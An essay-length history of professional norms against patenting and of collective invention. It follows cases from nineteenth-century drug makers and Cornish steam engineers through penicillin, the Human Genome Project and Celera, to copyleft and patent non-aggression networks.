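With Adrenalin, a hormone purified from the adrenal glands of animals, Parke-Davis tested how far doctors would go in accepting patents. The chemist Jokichi Takamine had obtained the patents, and Parke-Davis used them to sue H.K. Mulford, which sold a competing product. Judge Learned Hand ruled for Parke-Davis in 1911. The patents went beyond what Wood had been willing to accept in 1899. He had argued that people should be able to patent the process for extracting a drug that already existed in nature, but not the drug itself.

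In this dispute, one ethical firm, Parke-Davis, sued another, Mulford. Mulford had kept the norm against patents, but that gave it no defence, and it had no patents of its own to threaten Parke-Davis with or to trade for a licence. A firm that abandons the norm can therefore be just as dangerous to the firms that still keep it as a foreign company that never adopted it.

The AMA dropped its ban on physicians holding medical patents in 1912. Between 1914 and 1916 it pursued a plan to hold patents itself, in trust. It accepted Stewart's point that a patent can serve the public, but wanted the patents held by a body that was not in the business of selling drugs.

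After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the government seized German-owned patents and factories and sold them to American buyers. After the war, tariffs kept German drugs out. American firms could now own the kind of patents that had shut them out of the market a few years earlier. According to Godley and colleagues, Abbott acquired a valuable Bayer patent connected with aspirin and built a research-based business over the following decades. But most American firms struggled to use what they had gained, because few had the skill to make such drugs. Pharmaceutical output rose by only a little over a third between 1922 and 1928.

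Gabriel lists ten patents that Parke-Davis obtained between 1918 and 1929, six of them after 1923. Mulford was still refusing patents in 1921, ten years after losing in court. Perhaps some doctors still rewarded a firm for doing so, or Mulford's managers believed in the principle.

### How much German competition explains

The American norm against drug patents was under strain before German companies arrived with patented drugs, so German competition does not explain the change very well. Physicians and pharmacists were already introducing new remedies in the 1870s, some of them patented. Gabriel's research on Stewart's campaign to legitimize drug patents starts in 1879, and the AMA was debating patented prescriptions in 1881. The German drug antipyrine went on sale in 1884.

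German competition also explains why doctors changed their opinions better than it explains why firms changed what they did. Gabriel told Points that physicians and pharmacists had come to accept drug patents by about 1900, after some fifteen years of prescribing German synthetics. But Godley and colleagues find that American drug companies patented very little before the First World War, and that their patenting increased substantially only in the 1930s. By then the government had confiscated the German patents and priced German imports out of the market. If American firms had needed patents mainly to survive German competition, we would expect them to have sought them in the 1890s.

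They may have had little to patent in the 1890s, though, which makes research a strong rival explanation. Merck & Co., an American company that began as a German firm's subsidiary, spent 0.3% of its sales on research in 1929 and 3.9% in 1940. By the end of the 1930s it was also patenting more than any other leading American firm in Godley and colleagues' comparison. Patents and research grew together, so it is hard to say which drove the other. But some American firms were already arguing for patents in the 1880s, apparently well before most of the research that was supposed to need them.

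The history of the German industry suggests the same. *Building the “World's Pharmacy”* summarizes Johann Peter Murmann's argument that the lack of a national patent law before 1877 helped Germany's young dye industry grow, and that patents protected its interests once it was mature. The American ethical firms may have gone through something similar. A company that makes standard preparations benefits from the absence of patents because it can copy freely, but once it has a laboratory, it can lose from being copied. On this view, the norm would have weakened as the firms matured, even if no German drugs had been sold in America.

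American patent law also mattered because it let Bayer charge higher prices in the United States than elsewhere. If Congress had passed the 1849 bill, which would have ended all patents on medicines, Bayer would still have had a better product and a bigger laboratory than its American rivals, but it would not have had an American monopoly. An American firm could have copied Phenacetin freely and would have had less reason to envy Bayer's profits. This doesn't show that drug research could have done without patents, because German courts, by Wood's account, interpreted process patents so generously that they protected inventors quite well.

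Zaitchik puts more weight on the war and on the universities. In his account, the confiscated patents opened fields of research to American companies, which then needed academic scientists to work in them, and these partnerships ended the taboo. One of his examples did not involve German patents. Harry Steenbock, a biochemist at the University of Wisconsin, had developed a concentrated form of vitamin A but failed to get a patent on the process. Margarine makers used it to compete with butter from the state's dairy farmers, whose industry paid for much of his department's work. When he found a way to add vitamin D to food in 1923, he made sure to patent it. To avoid appearing greedy, he persuaded the university to set up a separate foundation to manage the patent. The foundation licensed it to several food companies but refused to license it to margarine makers. The University of Toronto's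 patent on insulin gave him a precedent.

German entry probably sped up a change already under way, and its main effect was on doctors. Before the synthetics, a patent or a secret formula was a fairly good sign that a remedy was worthless, so busy doctors could use it to screen remedies. The German drugs arrived as laboratories were learning to measure what a drug did in the body. Doctors who could read test results had less need to judge a medicine by whether somebody owned it. The ethical firms lost some of their premium because the absence of a patent was no longer as good a sign of quality.

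### When the gatekeeper wants what the outsider sells

Bayer needed American doctors to prescribe its drugs, so they could have punished it by refusing to prescribe Phenacetin until it gave up its patent or lowered its price. Designers, by contrast, cannot shame a chain store that wants nothing from them.

But a doctor who joined such a boycott would have withheld a useful drug from his own patient, who could get it from another doctor, and his refusal alone would have cost Bayer almost nothing. The same difficulty existed long before German synthetics. In 1849 Edwards, arguing for a ban on medicine patents, conceded that a physician who thought a patented medicine would help a patient "would not hesitate to write the prescription".

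Doctors did not want ordinary nostrums and despised the people who sold them, but they had little power over these sellers, who could manage without them. A man at one of the country's largest drug distributors told Wood that only about 10% of the trade in patent and proprietary medicines went through physicians, though Wood thought the true share was somewhat higher. The rest went straight to the public. Doctors did have power over the sellers whose products they needed, but they did not care to use it. They could therefore enforce the norm effectively only against the ethical firms, which depended on them for sales and were still selling goods that a doctor could easily buy elsewhere.

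This was awkward for the ethical firms. If doctors prescribed Bayer's patented drugs, an American manufacturer could fairly ask why it should lose their goodwill for patenting its own. Gabriel's account suggests that by about 1900 doctors had largely stopped treating foreign and domestic patents differently, and American firms could take out patents without provoking much anger. Doctors had first made an exception for drugs they wanted, and it was hard to limit that exception to foreign firms.

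They took their complaints about price to the government instead. The 1898 notice on Antipyrine ended by calling for a change in the patent laws. Such a change would have bound Bayer whether or not doctors boycotted it. The House of Representatives had set aside a similar bill in March 1849, when the patents at stake covered things like jaundice bitters and a cure for cancers.

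## Engineers who shared improvements with their rivals

American drug makers could refuse patents without losing much while they had few inventions of their own. Firms in two British industries of the same century kept improving their machinery, yet they gave the results away. The economic historian Robert C. Allen named this practice "collective invention" in 1983. Competing firms give up secrecy as well as patents. They tell each other how they built a new plant and how well it runs, and each uses what it learns to build a slightly better one.

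Allen's example was the iron industry of Cleveland, in the north-east of England, between 1850 and 1875. According to Nuvolari's *Collective Inventions*, a firm that cut its costs with a new design of blast furnace shared the information with its competitors, and even with firms thinking of entering the industry. Details spread through engineering societies, technical journals and visits to the works. Over the period, ironmasters saved fuel by raising the height of their furnaces from 50 to 80 feet and the temperature of the air they blew in from 600°F to 1,400°F. Cleveland's iron output grew from 275,000 tons in 1854, or 9% of British output, to 2 million tons in 1873, or 30%.

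Outsiders could learn from Cleveland's manufacturers without sharing anything in return. Eugene Schneider told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that the manufacturers explained their methods to any stranger they admitted to the works. He thought the district had grown quickly because of this openness, and that districts where everyone hid or patented their methods rarely advanced much.

Several conditions made sharing improvements worthwhile. No theory could predict how a new furnace would perform, so firms had to build one to find out, which was expensive. Sharing let each firm learn from every furnace in the district. Ironmasters hired engineers one job at a time, and an engineer who published a success was more likely to get the next job. Better furnaces also made the district's ore more valuable, so anyone who owned iron mines gained from a neighbour's improvement.

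### The Cornish pumping engines

The tin and copper mines of Cornwall needed steam engines to pump out water, and the coal for them came by sea from Wales. Engineers therefore judged an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could lift one foot on one bushel of coal. In the early 1770s the best engines of Thomas Newcomen's older design had a duty of 7 to 10 million. James Watt's engine, which condensed the steam in a separate vessel, eventually reached 26 million.

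Watt had patented the separate condenser in 1769, and Parliament extended the patent to 1800. He and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged each mine a third of what it saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine. The mine owners accepted these terms gladly at first, but came to hate them. The charges were highest in winter, when there was most water to pump and the mines produced least. The patent was also so broad that it blocked almost anyone else from improving the engine, as Jonathan Hornblower found after he patented a two-cylinder design in 1781. Some owners installed pirate engines, but Boulton and Watt sued the builders and won in 1799. The patent expired a year later, and Cornish mines never ordered another engine from Boulton and Watt.

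Engines did not improve straight away. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes a decade in which the owners enjoyed the savings and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers appointed Joel Lean, who was one of them, to publish a monthly report on each engine's performance. They wanted good designs to spread and the engineers to compete. Around the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine at a Cornish mine and let anyone copy it.

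William Pole, who wrote a treatise on the Cornish engine in 1844, calculated that improvements since 1821 had raised the average duty from 28 million to over 50 million. The duty of the best engines had risen from 47 million to over 100 million, nearly four times what Watt had achieved. High-pressure steam and the reports arrived together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But engineers clearly used the figures. In 1839 the Lean family published tables showing that duty rose with cylinder diameter up to about 80 inches, then fell. Twenty years later the engineer James Sims was advising mines to use cylinders no wider than 85 inches and install a second engine if they needed more power.

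Nuvolari attributes the sharing partly to the way Cornish mines raised money. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they cared more about the profits of the whole district than about one mine beating another. The engineers were rivals, but they worked from job to job, as in Cleveland, and a good figure in the reports advertised their skill. The idea did not catch on elsewhere. People suggested similar reports for the textile districts, but nobody produced them. An association of steam users in Manchester took the Cornish reports as its model in 1855, but it attracted only a small share of users, even though it let members use numbers instead of names.

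### What happened to Cornish engineers who took out patents

Arthur Woolf returned to Cornwall in 1812 with a patented engine and offered it on much the same terms as Boulton and Watt, for a share of the fuel savings. Most mine owners waited to install one until the patent expired in 1818. When Woolf invented an important new valve in 1823, he did not patent it. Sims patented a two-cylinder engine in 1841. His first ranked second in the reports for efficiency, but other engineers and mine owners mostly refused to adopt the design because it was patented.

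Before 1813, Cornwall accounted for 9.4% of English steam-engine patents, more than any county outside the London area. From 1813 to 1852, when its engineers were the best in the country, its share was 0.9%. A few engineers still took out patents, including Trevithick on other steam inventions.

The mine owners were gatekeepers, like the American physicians, but they enforced the norm much better because they could wait. An owner who turned down Woolf's engine could use a good unpatented one and burn some extra coal for a few years, whereas a doctor who refused to prescribe a patented fever drug had a patient who was already sick. In the 1770s, when the owners had no good alternative to Watt's engine, they were no stricter than the doctors and accepted his terms.

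The Cornish practice declined mainly because of a mining recession, not because of patents or outsiders. In 1847 William West, a leading engineer who believed Lean's reports understated his engines' duty, withdrew the engines and had them listed in a rival publication. Several other engineers followed him, but most engines stayed in Lean's reports. Mining went into recession after the 1850s. Engineers learned by building new engines, and as mines ordered fewer of them, the average duty slowly fell. The reports continued until 1904, but their best years were over by about 1870.

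### Why sharing cost so little

Bessen and Nuvolari (2019), in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, argue that a firm that tells its rivals how to cut costs need not lose its own gain while the new technology is competing with an older, more expensive one. Economists usually expect the rivals to cut prices and wipe out that gain.

Suppose cloth costs 10 a yard to weave by hand and 6 by machine, leaving aside the cost of the machine. Skilled mechanics are scarce, so the machine-owners cannot supply the whole market, and the price stays near 10. If one of them finds a way to weave for 5, it earns about 5 a yard whether or not it tells the other machine-owners, because the hand weavers' costs set the price. Once machines have replaced the hand weavers, competition among machine-owners sets the price. If all of them can weave for 5, the price falls to 5 and nobody makes a profit.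 A firm that kept the improvement to itself could sell at just under 6 and earn almost 1 a yard. In Bessen and Nuvolari's model, a patent on an improvement is worth over four times as much after the old technology has gone.

In 1817 William Gilmour built a power loom for a mill in Rhode Island and did not patent it. The Boston Manufacturing Company, another early manufacturer, patented its looms and charged other mills a single fee of $15 for each one they built. But the company earned over $200 a year from each loom weaving cloth in its own mill, so it soon largely stopped selling licences. Power looms of 1835 needed 79% less labour than handlooms to weave a yard of coarse cloth, mostly because of inventions whose owners had not patented them or did not enforce their patents. Power looms had driven out handloom weaving of coarse cloth by 1833. The number of loom patents then rose sharply,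 and inventors patented all the important improvements of the 1840s and 1850s.

American makers of Bessemer steel shared less openly. From 1866 they pooled their patents, and any firm that paid a modest fee received plans, training and the right to visit one of the works, but had to open its own plant to the pool. The members stopped admitting new firms in 1877. That year their steel passed half of the American market for rails, most of which had previously been iron or imported, and their main competition was now likely to be each other rather than iron.

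Rivals outside the group can therefore help keep its members sharing, as long as the rivals' technology is worse. In the drug trade, the German firms outside the group were dangerous because they had better products.

Sharing can also pay directly. Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003), in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, model firms that improve a machine or process they use themselves. If a firm reveals its improvement, rival users can copy it. But a manufacturer can also refine it and sell the result to every user, including the firm that thought of it. In simplified form, revealing pays if

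G > αB

where G is what the manufacturer's refinements are worth to the innovator, B is what the innovation is worth to its rivals, and α is the share of the rivals' gain that comes out of the innovator's profits. Suppose G is 2 and B is 5. If the firms sell in different towns and α is 0.2, revealing costs the innovator 1 and brings in 2. If they compete for the same customers and α is 0.6, it costs 3, and the innovator should keep quiet. Harhoff and colleagues conclude that free revealing pays under realistic conditions.

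In this model, an outsider that uses the improvement without giving anything back does harm only if it takes the innovator's customers. An outsider that patents the refined version is more dangerous because it can charge the innovator for the refinements, which reduces G.

### Aeroplanes and home computers

Cornish mine owners sold metal, and better engines made it cheaper to produce. The experimenters who developed the aeroplane and the personal computer, by contrast, could sell the inventions they shared.

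In the 1890s, people trying to build flying machines published their designs and measurements freely. Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer, collected their results in a book and passed news between them by letter. Lawrence Hargrave, who developed the box kite in Australia, refused to patent his work. Wilbur and Orville Wright learned from this network, and Wilbur described their gliders in a public lecture in 1901. But once they worked out how to control a glider, they became secretive. They applied for a patent in 1903, received it in 1906, and from 1909 sued other aircraft makers, including Glenn Curtiss. Chanute criticized them publicly, which badly damaged their friendship but did not stop the lawsuits. *Historical look at Open Innovation* (2012) quotes Bessen and Nuvolari's judgement that aggressive patenting ended a period of extensive sharing in aviation.

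The Wright brothers used what other experimenters had published and contributed to it, then claimed exclusive rights over an improvement. Patentees in Cornwall had to sell to mine owners who disliked patents, but the Wrights could look for buyers among governments and investors who had no part in the experimenters' norm of sharing.

Meyer (2003), in *Episodes of Collective Invention*, finds a similar process in personal computing between 1975 and 1985. The Homebrew Computer Club, whose members built their own machines, first met in a garage in Menlo Park, California, on 5 March 1975, according to the Computer History Museum. A participant recalls in FoundSF's *Homebrew Computer Club* that a man who sold parts kits gave away a processor chip at the end of an early meeting. Members traded circuit diagrams and software, and Steve Wozniak handed out the plans for the machine that became the Apple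 I.

The club also faced a complaint from an outsider, Bill Gates, whose young company sold a version of the programming language BASIC that hobbyists copied for each other. In 1976 he sent the club's newsletter an open letter accusing the hobbyists of theft. The club continued until 1986, and its members slowly left to run their own companies, according to the podcast The History of Computing (2020).

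Some people at the early meetings already ran small businesses, so commerce and sharing could coexist for a while. Giving away a chip or a diagram might even win customers for a firm that sold kits. A company about to launch a finished computer had more to lose by explaining how it worked.

*Network of Tinkerers* (Meyer, 2007) models when people leave a network whose members share their discoveries. Tinkerers want to improve a technology but do not yet see a way to make money from it, and nobody knows which approach will work. They share their discoveries because secrecy would earn them nothing and sharing gets them other people's discoveries in return. They stop sharing when they see a way to make a product that would be worth more to them than staying in the network.

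On this account, a tinkerer's expectations matter more than actual sales. The Wrights, for example, stopped talking openly years before they sold an aeroplane. An outsider could also break up a network without copying anything from it, by making enough money to convince its members that a market existed.

### An experiment on who shares first

In all these episodes people had already begun to share. *Initiating private-collective innovation* (Gächter, von Krogh and Haefliger, 2010) examines what makes people start sharing before a community exists to reward them. It reports an experiment with 228 students at two Swiss universities. One player, the leader, chose whether to share knowledge or conceal it, and then a second player, the follower, chose between the same two options. The instructions called the options "left" and "right" so that the word "share" would not influence anyone.

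The payoffs in points were as follows, with the leader's first:

| | Follower shares | Follower conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader shares** | 30, 30 | 10, 30 + F |
| **Leader conceals** | 30 + L, 10 | 10, 10 |

F is the bonus the follower can earn by combining the leader's knowledge with their own and keeping the result to themselves, and L is the equivalent bonus for the leader. Each bonus could be 0, 10, 20 or 30, and every student played all 16 combinations without learning the results until the end. Followers said in advance what they would do if the leader shared and if the leader concealed.

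A follower who cares only about money would be indifferent between sharing and concealing when the bonus F is 0, and should always conceal when it is higher. In the experiment, about 73% of followers shared in return after a leader shared when F was 0. Only 20% to 29% did when F was 10, and 10% to 14% when it was 30. A standard model of fairness, in which people dislike earning either more or less than their partner, predicted 70% with no bonus and 40% with one, so even a small bonus reduced sharing more than the model predicted.

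Leaders seem to have anticipated this. When neither player could gain from exclusivity, 84% of leaders shared, but only 17.5% did when both bonuses were 30. Compared with no bonuses, giving the follower a bonus of 10 lowered the chance that both would share by 46 percentage points, while giving it to the leader instead lowered the chance by 20 points.

The first person to share information has the most to fear from what the listener could do with it. A group may be willing to share among its own members but hesitate to publish if an outsider could sell the result. Gächter and colleagues suggest that open-source software licences help because they limit what a follower can earn from exclusivity.

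The students played for small sums, with strangers they would not knowingly meet again. A Cornish engineer who hid his results while using everyone else's would have had to ask the same mine managers for his next job. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how sharing starts than about how long an established norm can last. Sharing was also free in the experiment. If it had cost players even a small amount, the game would have been a prisoner's dilemma, in which selfish players never share.

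### Which groups kept sharing

Cornish mines shared improvements for decades, while sharing in American weaving lasted about sixteen years. Common ownership probably explains much of the difference. An investor who owns part of two mines benefits when one helps the other save money. It also helps if neighbours are not competing for the same few customers. In the 1860s Cornish mines had about a tenth of the world market, so a cheaper pump at the next mine did little to lower the price of metal.

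Small improvements are also easier to give away than large ones. Pole found that the Cornish engine had changed so gradually that he could hardly say who had made each improvement. An engineer who withheld one would have gained little and lost access to the rest. The Wrights' method of control, by contrast, was valuable enough to build a business on, and a patent lawyer could describe it in a single document.

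But the size of an invention cannot be the whole explanation. Trevithick's high-pressure engine was a large advance, and sharing flourished after it. The mine owners who benefited did not want to sell engines, and they had recently shown their hostility to people who charged royalties. A breakthrough most threatens sharing within a group when a member can sell it to buyers who do not care about the group's norm.

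Historians disagree about how common these groups were. Allen guessed that collective invention was probably the most important source of inventions in the nineteenth century. Joel Mokyr counts only three well-documented successes, including Cleveland and Cornwall, and calls the practice "vulnerable and ephemeral" because it needed unusual circumstances. Nuvolari replies with other likely examples, from Dutch millwrights to the builders of steamboats on American rivers. The steamboat engines developed in the western river towns improved greatly, yet people there received only about 40 of the more than 600 American steam-engine patents issued up to 1847.

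More examples of success cannot settle whether sharing survives rivals who do not share, because the surviving records favour groups that succeeded. Lean's reports ran for 93 years and left historians a long series of figures. If a few ironmasters had agreed to share and given up after one of them took out a patent, they would have left hardly any trace. Gächter and colleagues make the related point that modern researchers can easily find innovators who shared their knowledge, but have great difficulty finding those who considered it and decided not to.

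Patent records do not show how common sharing was, because inventors who did not patent may have kept their methods secret. *Patent Laws and Innovation* (Moser, 2012) reports that only 11% of the British inventions shown at the Great Exhibition of 1851 had patents. The share was under 5% for chemicals, where secrecy protected inventors well enough because rivals could not yet work out from a finished dye how its maker had produced it.

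## Outsiders who patent or resell what was left free, and the licences written against them

The Wright brothers learned from experimenters who published freely, then patented an improvement and sued people who used it. Many people in Britain came to believe that American companies had done much the same with penicillin. In the usual version, British scientists discovered the drug and declined to patent it, and Americans then patented it and charged Britain to use it. In August 1949, NZPA-Reuter's *Britain Pays For Stupidity Over Research* relayed a London newspaper's complaint that Britain was paying Americans high royalties for this reason.

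### What Britain paid for

Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and by 1941 a team at Oxford led by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain had used it to make penicillin, a drug that worked in patients. According to *The Discovery of Penicillin*, Chain thought a patent essential, while Florey and others thought it unethical to patent something that saved lives. Garrison (2021), in *Ensuring that intellectual property rights aren’t a barrier to scaling-up*, adds that the British were already angry about Steenbock's American patent on adding vitamin D to food, which built on British research. One civil servant complained of having to pay "a tribute to a foreigner" who had contributed relatively little. Oxford still took out no patents on penicillin.

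British manufacturers were busy with war work, so in 1941 Florey and Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States. At a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, Andrew Moyer and his colleagues found a more productive strain and better ways to grow it. Pfizer, which had long grown moulds in liquid to make an industrial cleaner, built a 7,000-gallon penicillin tank in 1943. By 1944, according to the University of Oxford's *Penicillin and the Antibiotic Revolution*, America was making forty times as much penicillin as Britain. The American government had waived its antitrust rules so that the companies could share their methods. The companies became much less open once the war ended and they could sell what they knew.

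*Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics* (Bud, 2011) finds that very few patents covered penicillin itself. British law at the time allowed patents on ways of making a drug but not on the drug, and anyone in the United States was free to use the Peoria laboratory's discoveries. Moyer tried to get patents abroad, but Merck contested them and did not enforce rights in Britain. British companies did pay American ones, as the popular story says. Glaxo paid Merck half a million pounds in the decade to 1956, about 3% of Glaxo's net profits, but Bud concludes that this money bought unpatented know-how about growing mould in deep tanks.

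Some of his evidence comes from an investigation that Merck carried out while the British public was complaining, so Merck had a reason to find that it was charging no royalties. Other sources give patents a slightly larger role. Cozzoli (2025), in *Liaisons dangereuses*, agrees that nobody had patented the key technologies, or could have, but reports that the major European drug companies bought both know-how and patent licences from American firms. In Hansard (1960), the record of British parliamentary debates, a minister says that many people held British patents on kinds of penicillin and ways of making them, though he did not know what anyone paid. Many of these patents may have covered the newer versions of the drug that companies developed in the 1950s.

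Know-how still seems to have mattered more. France, Germany, Japan and several other countries tried to make penicillin during the war from what Fleming and Florey had published, but failed to produce it on a large scale. A Dutch company in Delft that developed its own mould and methods avoided the patent disputes. Oxford's decision not to patent also had little effect on the bill. Patents on the methods of Florey's team would have been worth little by 1946, because deep tanks had replaced the bedpans and ceramic pots in which Oxford grew its mould.

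Penicillin is a weaker example of enclosure than its reputation suggests. American companies took exclusive rights over some improvements, but they profited mainly from skills they kept to themselves. Defensive publication would not have helped Britain much, because it does not stop rivals from keeping secret what they learn later.

The story changed British policy anyway. In November 1947 Harold Wilson, the minister for trade, told Parliament he hoped to set up a public body to hold patents on state-funded inventions (Hansard, 1947). Parliament created the National Research Development Corporation the next year, and a Labour-supporting newspaper announced it with the headline "5 million to stop foreigners filching our ideas". Britain also changed its law to allow patents on drugs. When Oxford scientists developed another family of antibiotics, the cephalosporins, the corporation patented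 them around the world. Bodleian Archives' *National Research Development Corporation (NRDC)* puts the royalties at £152 million, which the corporation shared with the inventors.

*Penicillin and the new Elizabethans* (Bud, 1998) recounts that critics were still drawing the comparison with penicillin in the 1980s, when they attacked the failure to patent monoclonal antibodies discovered in Cambridge. British scientists' reluctance to patent gave way partly because people believed that foreigners had exploited it, so outsiders can apparently help to end a norm without having taken very much.

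### The public genome project and Celera

The Human Genome Project, a largely government-funded effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, began in 1990. About 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda in February 1996 to plan the work. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* recounts that they agreed to put raw data on the internet immediately, with no period of private use for the laboratory that produced it, and pledged not to seek patents. In practice, this meant releasing data within 24 hours, whereas the previous American policy had allowed six months.

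*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces this rule to biologists studying a nematode worm, who shared unfinished data to check its quality and coordinate their work. The genome project had the same practical needs, and its leaders also worried that patents on genes would hold back research, but defence against outsiders was not the rule's main purpose.

In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter launched Celera, a company that planned to sequence the human genome within three years. Celera could download the public project's new sequences every day without having to give anything in return. It combined them with its own data, which it did not release on the same terms. Anyone could view Celera's sequence on its website or order a free DVD, but only after agreeing not to redistribute the data or use them commercially without a licence. Drug companies reportedly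 paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Celera also applied for patents on genes, but the patent office did not grant most of them.

The public project kept its rule and sped up. It moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft before then, changes that many observers attributed to Celera's arrival. Both sides published their drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft and put the sequences in the public domain. Celera's customers had known this would happen, but Venter said they signed up anyway because they did not want to wait.

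Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, tracked the 1,682 genes, about 6% of all known human genes, that only Celera had sequenced by 2001. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers linking each of these genes to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on about 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

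Celera may not have caused the difference. The public project had first targeted some genes of known medical value, so those left to Celera may simply have been less interesting. To address this, Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that papers about them became more frequent once the public project had released them. Williams then compared the Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003, since earlier research gave no sign that either group was more promising. The genes that stayed with Celera a year longer soon attracted as many new papers each year as the others, but scientists still knew less about them years later.

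She estimates that, overall, Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. That is a large effect for rights that lasted two years at most and under which academics could use the data freely for non-commercial work. She cautions that this does not settle whether Celera's entry was bad for science. If competition from Celera brought the whole genome forward by a couple of years, research on all the other genes started sooner, which could easily outweigh the loss on the 6% of genes covered by Celera's rights.

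### What public money contributed

The Bermuda rule probably survived because the money was public and charitable. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing. They had more power over laboratories than the American physicians had ever had over drug makers, because a laboratory that held back data could expect it to count against its next grant application. Germany, France and Japan had policies on access to publicly funded data that conflicted with the rule, and they had to make exceptions to stay in the project.

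Grants also removed much of the temptation to defect. The genome laboratories did not depend on sales, so Celera could not take their customers, and publishing data cost them little income. They could still lose scientific credit, and between 1998 and 2003 the project revised its rules several times to protect laboratories that planned to publish their own analyses.

The same money paid for the sequencing that ended Celera's advantage. A group of companies could have adopted a 24-hour rule just as easily, but they would have had to pay to sequence Celera's genes again, and the only return would have been that everyone could use them.

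### Publishing before anyone can patent

Drug companies feared the same kind of enclosure of SNPs, the places where one person's DNA commonly differs from another's by a single letter. Researchers use them to look for genes involved in disease. If small firms patented thousands of them, a drug company might need thousands of licences. In 1999 ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust set up the SNP Consortium to find SNPs and give them away.

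Besides publishing its discoveries, the consortium filed patent applications to establish the date of each one. It then gave up its claim to a patent, so that the application served only as evidence against later applicants. By 2001 it had helped to map well over a million SNPs, several times its original target.

This only prevents an outsider from patenting the same SNP. A company that contributed no money can still use the whole collection, and it can patent a diagnostic test based on one of the SNPs if the test is inventive enough. The drug companies could accept that because they made their money from drugs and, like the Cornish mine owners, wanted a cheap input.

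### Holding a patent to keep a field open

Owning a patent lets a group attach conditions to its use, which publishing alone does not. When the discoverers of insulin at the University of Toronto sought a patent in 1922, they told the university's president that they wanted it only to stop someone else from getting one. Each transferred their rights to the university for a dollar.

The University of Toronto had brought in the American drug company Eli Lilly to produce insulin in quantity, and George Walden, a chemist there, found a much better way to purify it. Lilly applied for a patent on his method, which could have given the company control of the only insulin that could compete in the market. Toronto objected, and Lilly had to negotiate because it was working under the university's licence. Other manufacturers eventually got access to the method. If the university had only published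 its discovery, it would have had much less to bargain with.

Such a patent lets outsiders make the product only on the holder's terms. Its weakness is that everyone has to trust the holder. The Wisconsin vitamin D foundation, for instance, shut out margarine makers. Toronto's committee used its licences to control quality as well as to prevent a monopoly, and it charged royalties, which it spent on research.

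Penicillin might have ended up under a similar arrangement. During the war, officials feared that one company would patent a way to synthesise the drug. According to Garrison, someone proposed a national trust that would own every penicillin patent. The British and American governments instead negotiated an agreement that gave themselves and Merck royalty-free licences for all relevant patents, and gave narrower rights to companies they thought had contributed less. The governments never used the agreement, because nobody found a commercially workable synthetic method in time.

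A company can also give up a patent it already controls. Merck had secured exclusive rights to streptomycin, the antibiotic that Selman Waksman's team discovered at Rutgers University. In 1945 Waksman asked Merck to let others make the drug, and the company transferred the patent rights to Rutgers at no cost and took a non-exclusive licence.

### Licences that make the user share

Copyleft lets authors use their power to exclude people as a way to require sharing. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a program, and it lets the author set the terms on which others may copy it. In 1989 the programmer Richard Stallman, who believed that people should be free to study and change the software they use, published the GNU General Public License. Anyone may copy, alter and sell a program under this licence, but whoever distributes an altered version must release it under the same licence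 and provide its source code, the form that programmers can read and edit.

Under a copyleft licence, an outsider can still make money from the program but cannot sell a closed version. The licence shuts outsiders out of the pool, as the insiders did in the ten-firm example, but only those who want to distribute improvements without sharing them. A company that breaks the terms loses its permission to copy the program and the author can sue, so enforcement does not depend on embarrassment.

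The original licence's conditions apply only when someone distributes a program, so a company that alters a program and runs it on its own servers for customers to use over the internet can keep its changes secret. The Affero version, which appeared in its current form in 2007, requires such a company to offer its changes to those customers.

Patentleft applies the idea of copyleft to inventions. In 2005 CAMBIA, a research institute in Australia, began to license its patented tools for modifying plants on the condition that users shared any improvements with one another. Users could still patent and sell the crops they made with the tools. Patentleft is harder to use than copyleft, which costs a scattered group of volunteers nothing. A group has to pay for a patent in every country where it wants one, and patents expire much sooner than copyright.

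The World Health Organization and UNICEF tried something similar with know-how after the war. According to Garrison, they offered to help India build a publicly owned penicillin factory, provided that it shared any new methods with other public factories in their network. Merck offered its own know-how in return for fifteen years of royalties and further payments after that. India accepted the agencies' offer, and the factory began producing at scale in 1955.

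Licence conditions meant to stop outsiders from patenting shared work can make that work harder to share. The International HapMap Project, which mapped human genetic variation, at first made users promise not to take out patents that would block other people's access to its data. Public databases could not include the data under that condition, because they let anyone download everything without restrictions. The project dropped the requirement in 2004.

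### Agreements not to sue, and owners with nothing to lose

Large technology companies hold thousands of patents each, and almost any product they sell might infringe some of their rivals'. They usually don't sue each other, because a company that did would soon be sued in return. The Open Invention Network puts this restraint into a contract. IBM, Sony, Red Hat and others founded it in 2005 to protect Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Members license their patents to each other, without charge, for use in a long list of Linux-related software. Microsoft, whose executives had once treated Linux as an enemy, joined in 2018 with about 60,000 patents.

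Neither the contract nor the threat of a countersuit restrains a company that owns patents but makes no products. Suppose a patent holder could win 10 million from a software firm, and a lawsuit would cost each side 3 million. If the holder also sells software, and the firm could win back 8 million with its own patents, the holder would net 2 million in damages but spend 3 million on lawyers, so suing would lose it 1 million. If the holder sells nothing, the firm cannot countersue for infringement, however many patents it owns, and the holder expects to gain 7 million.

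Many patents held by companies that make their living from patent lawsuits once belonged to ordinary companies, which sold them when they needed money or changed business. Google, Canon, SAP and others started the LOT Network in 2014 to protect its members from such sales. If a member's patent passes to a company that lives off lawsuits, all the other members automatically receive a licence to it. Members can otherwise sell their patents and even sue each other. The new owner can still sue firms outside the network, which gives them a reason to join that free sharing of improvements does not. The arrangement does not cover patents that members never owned.

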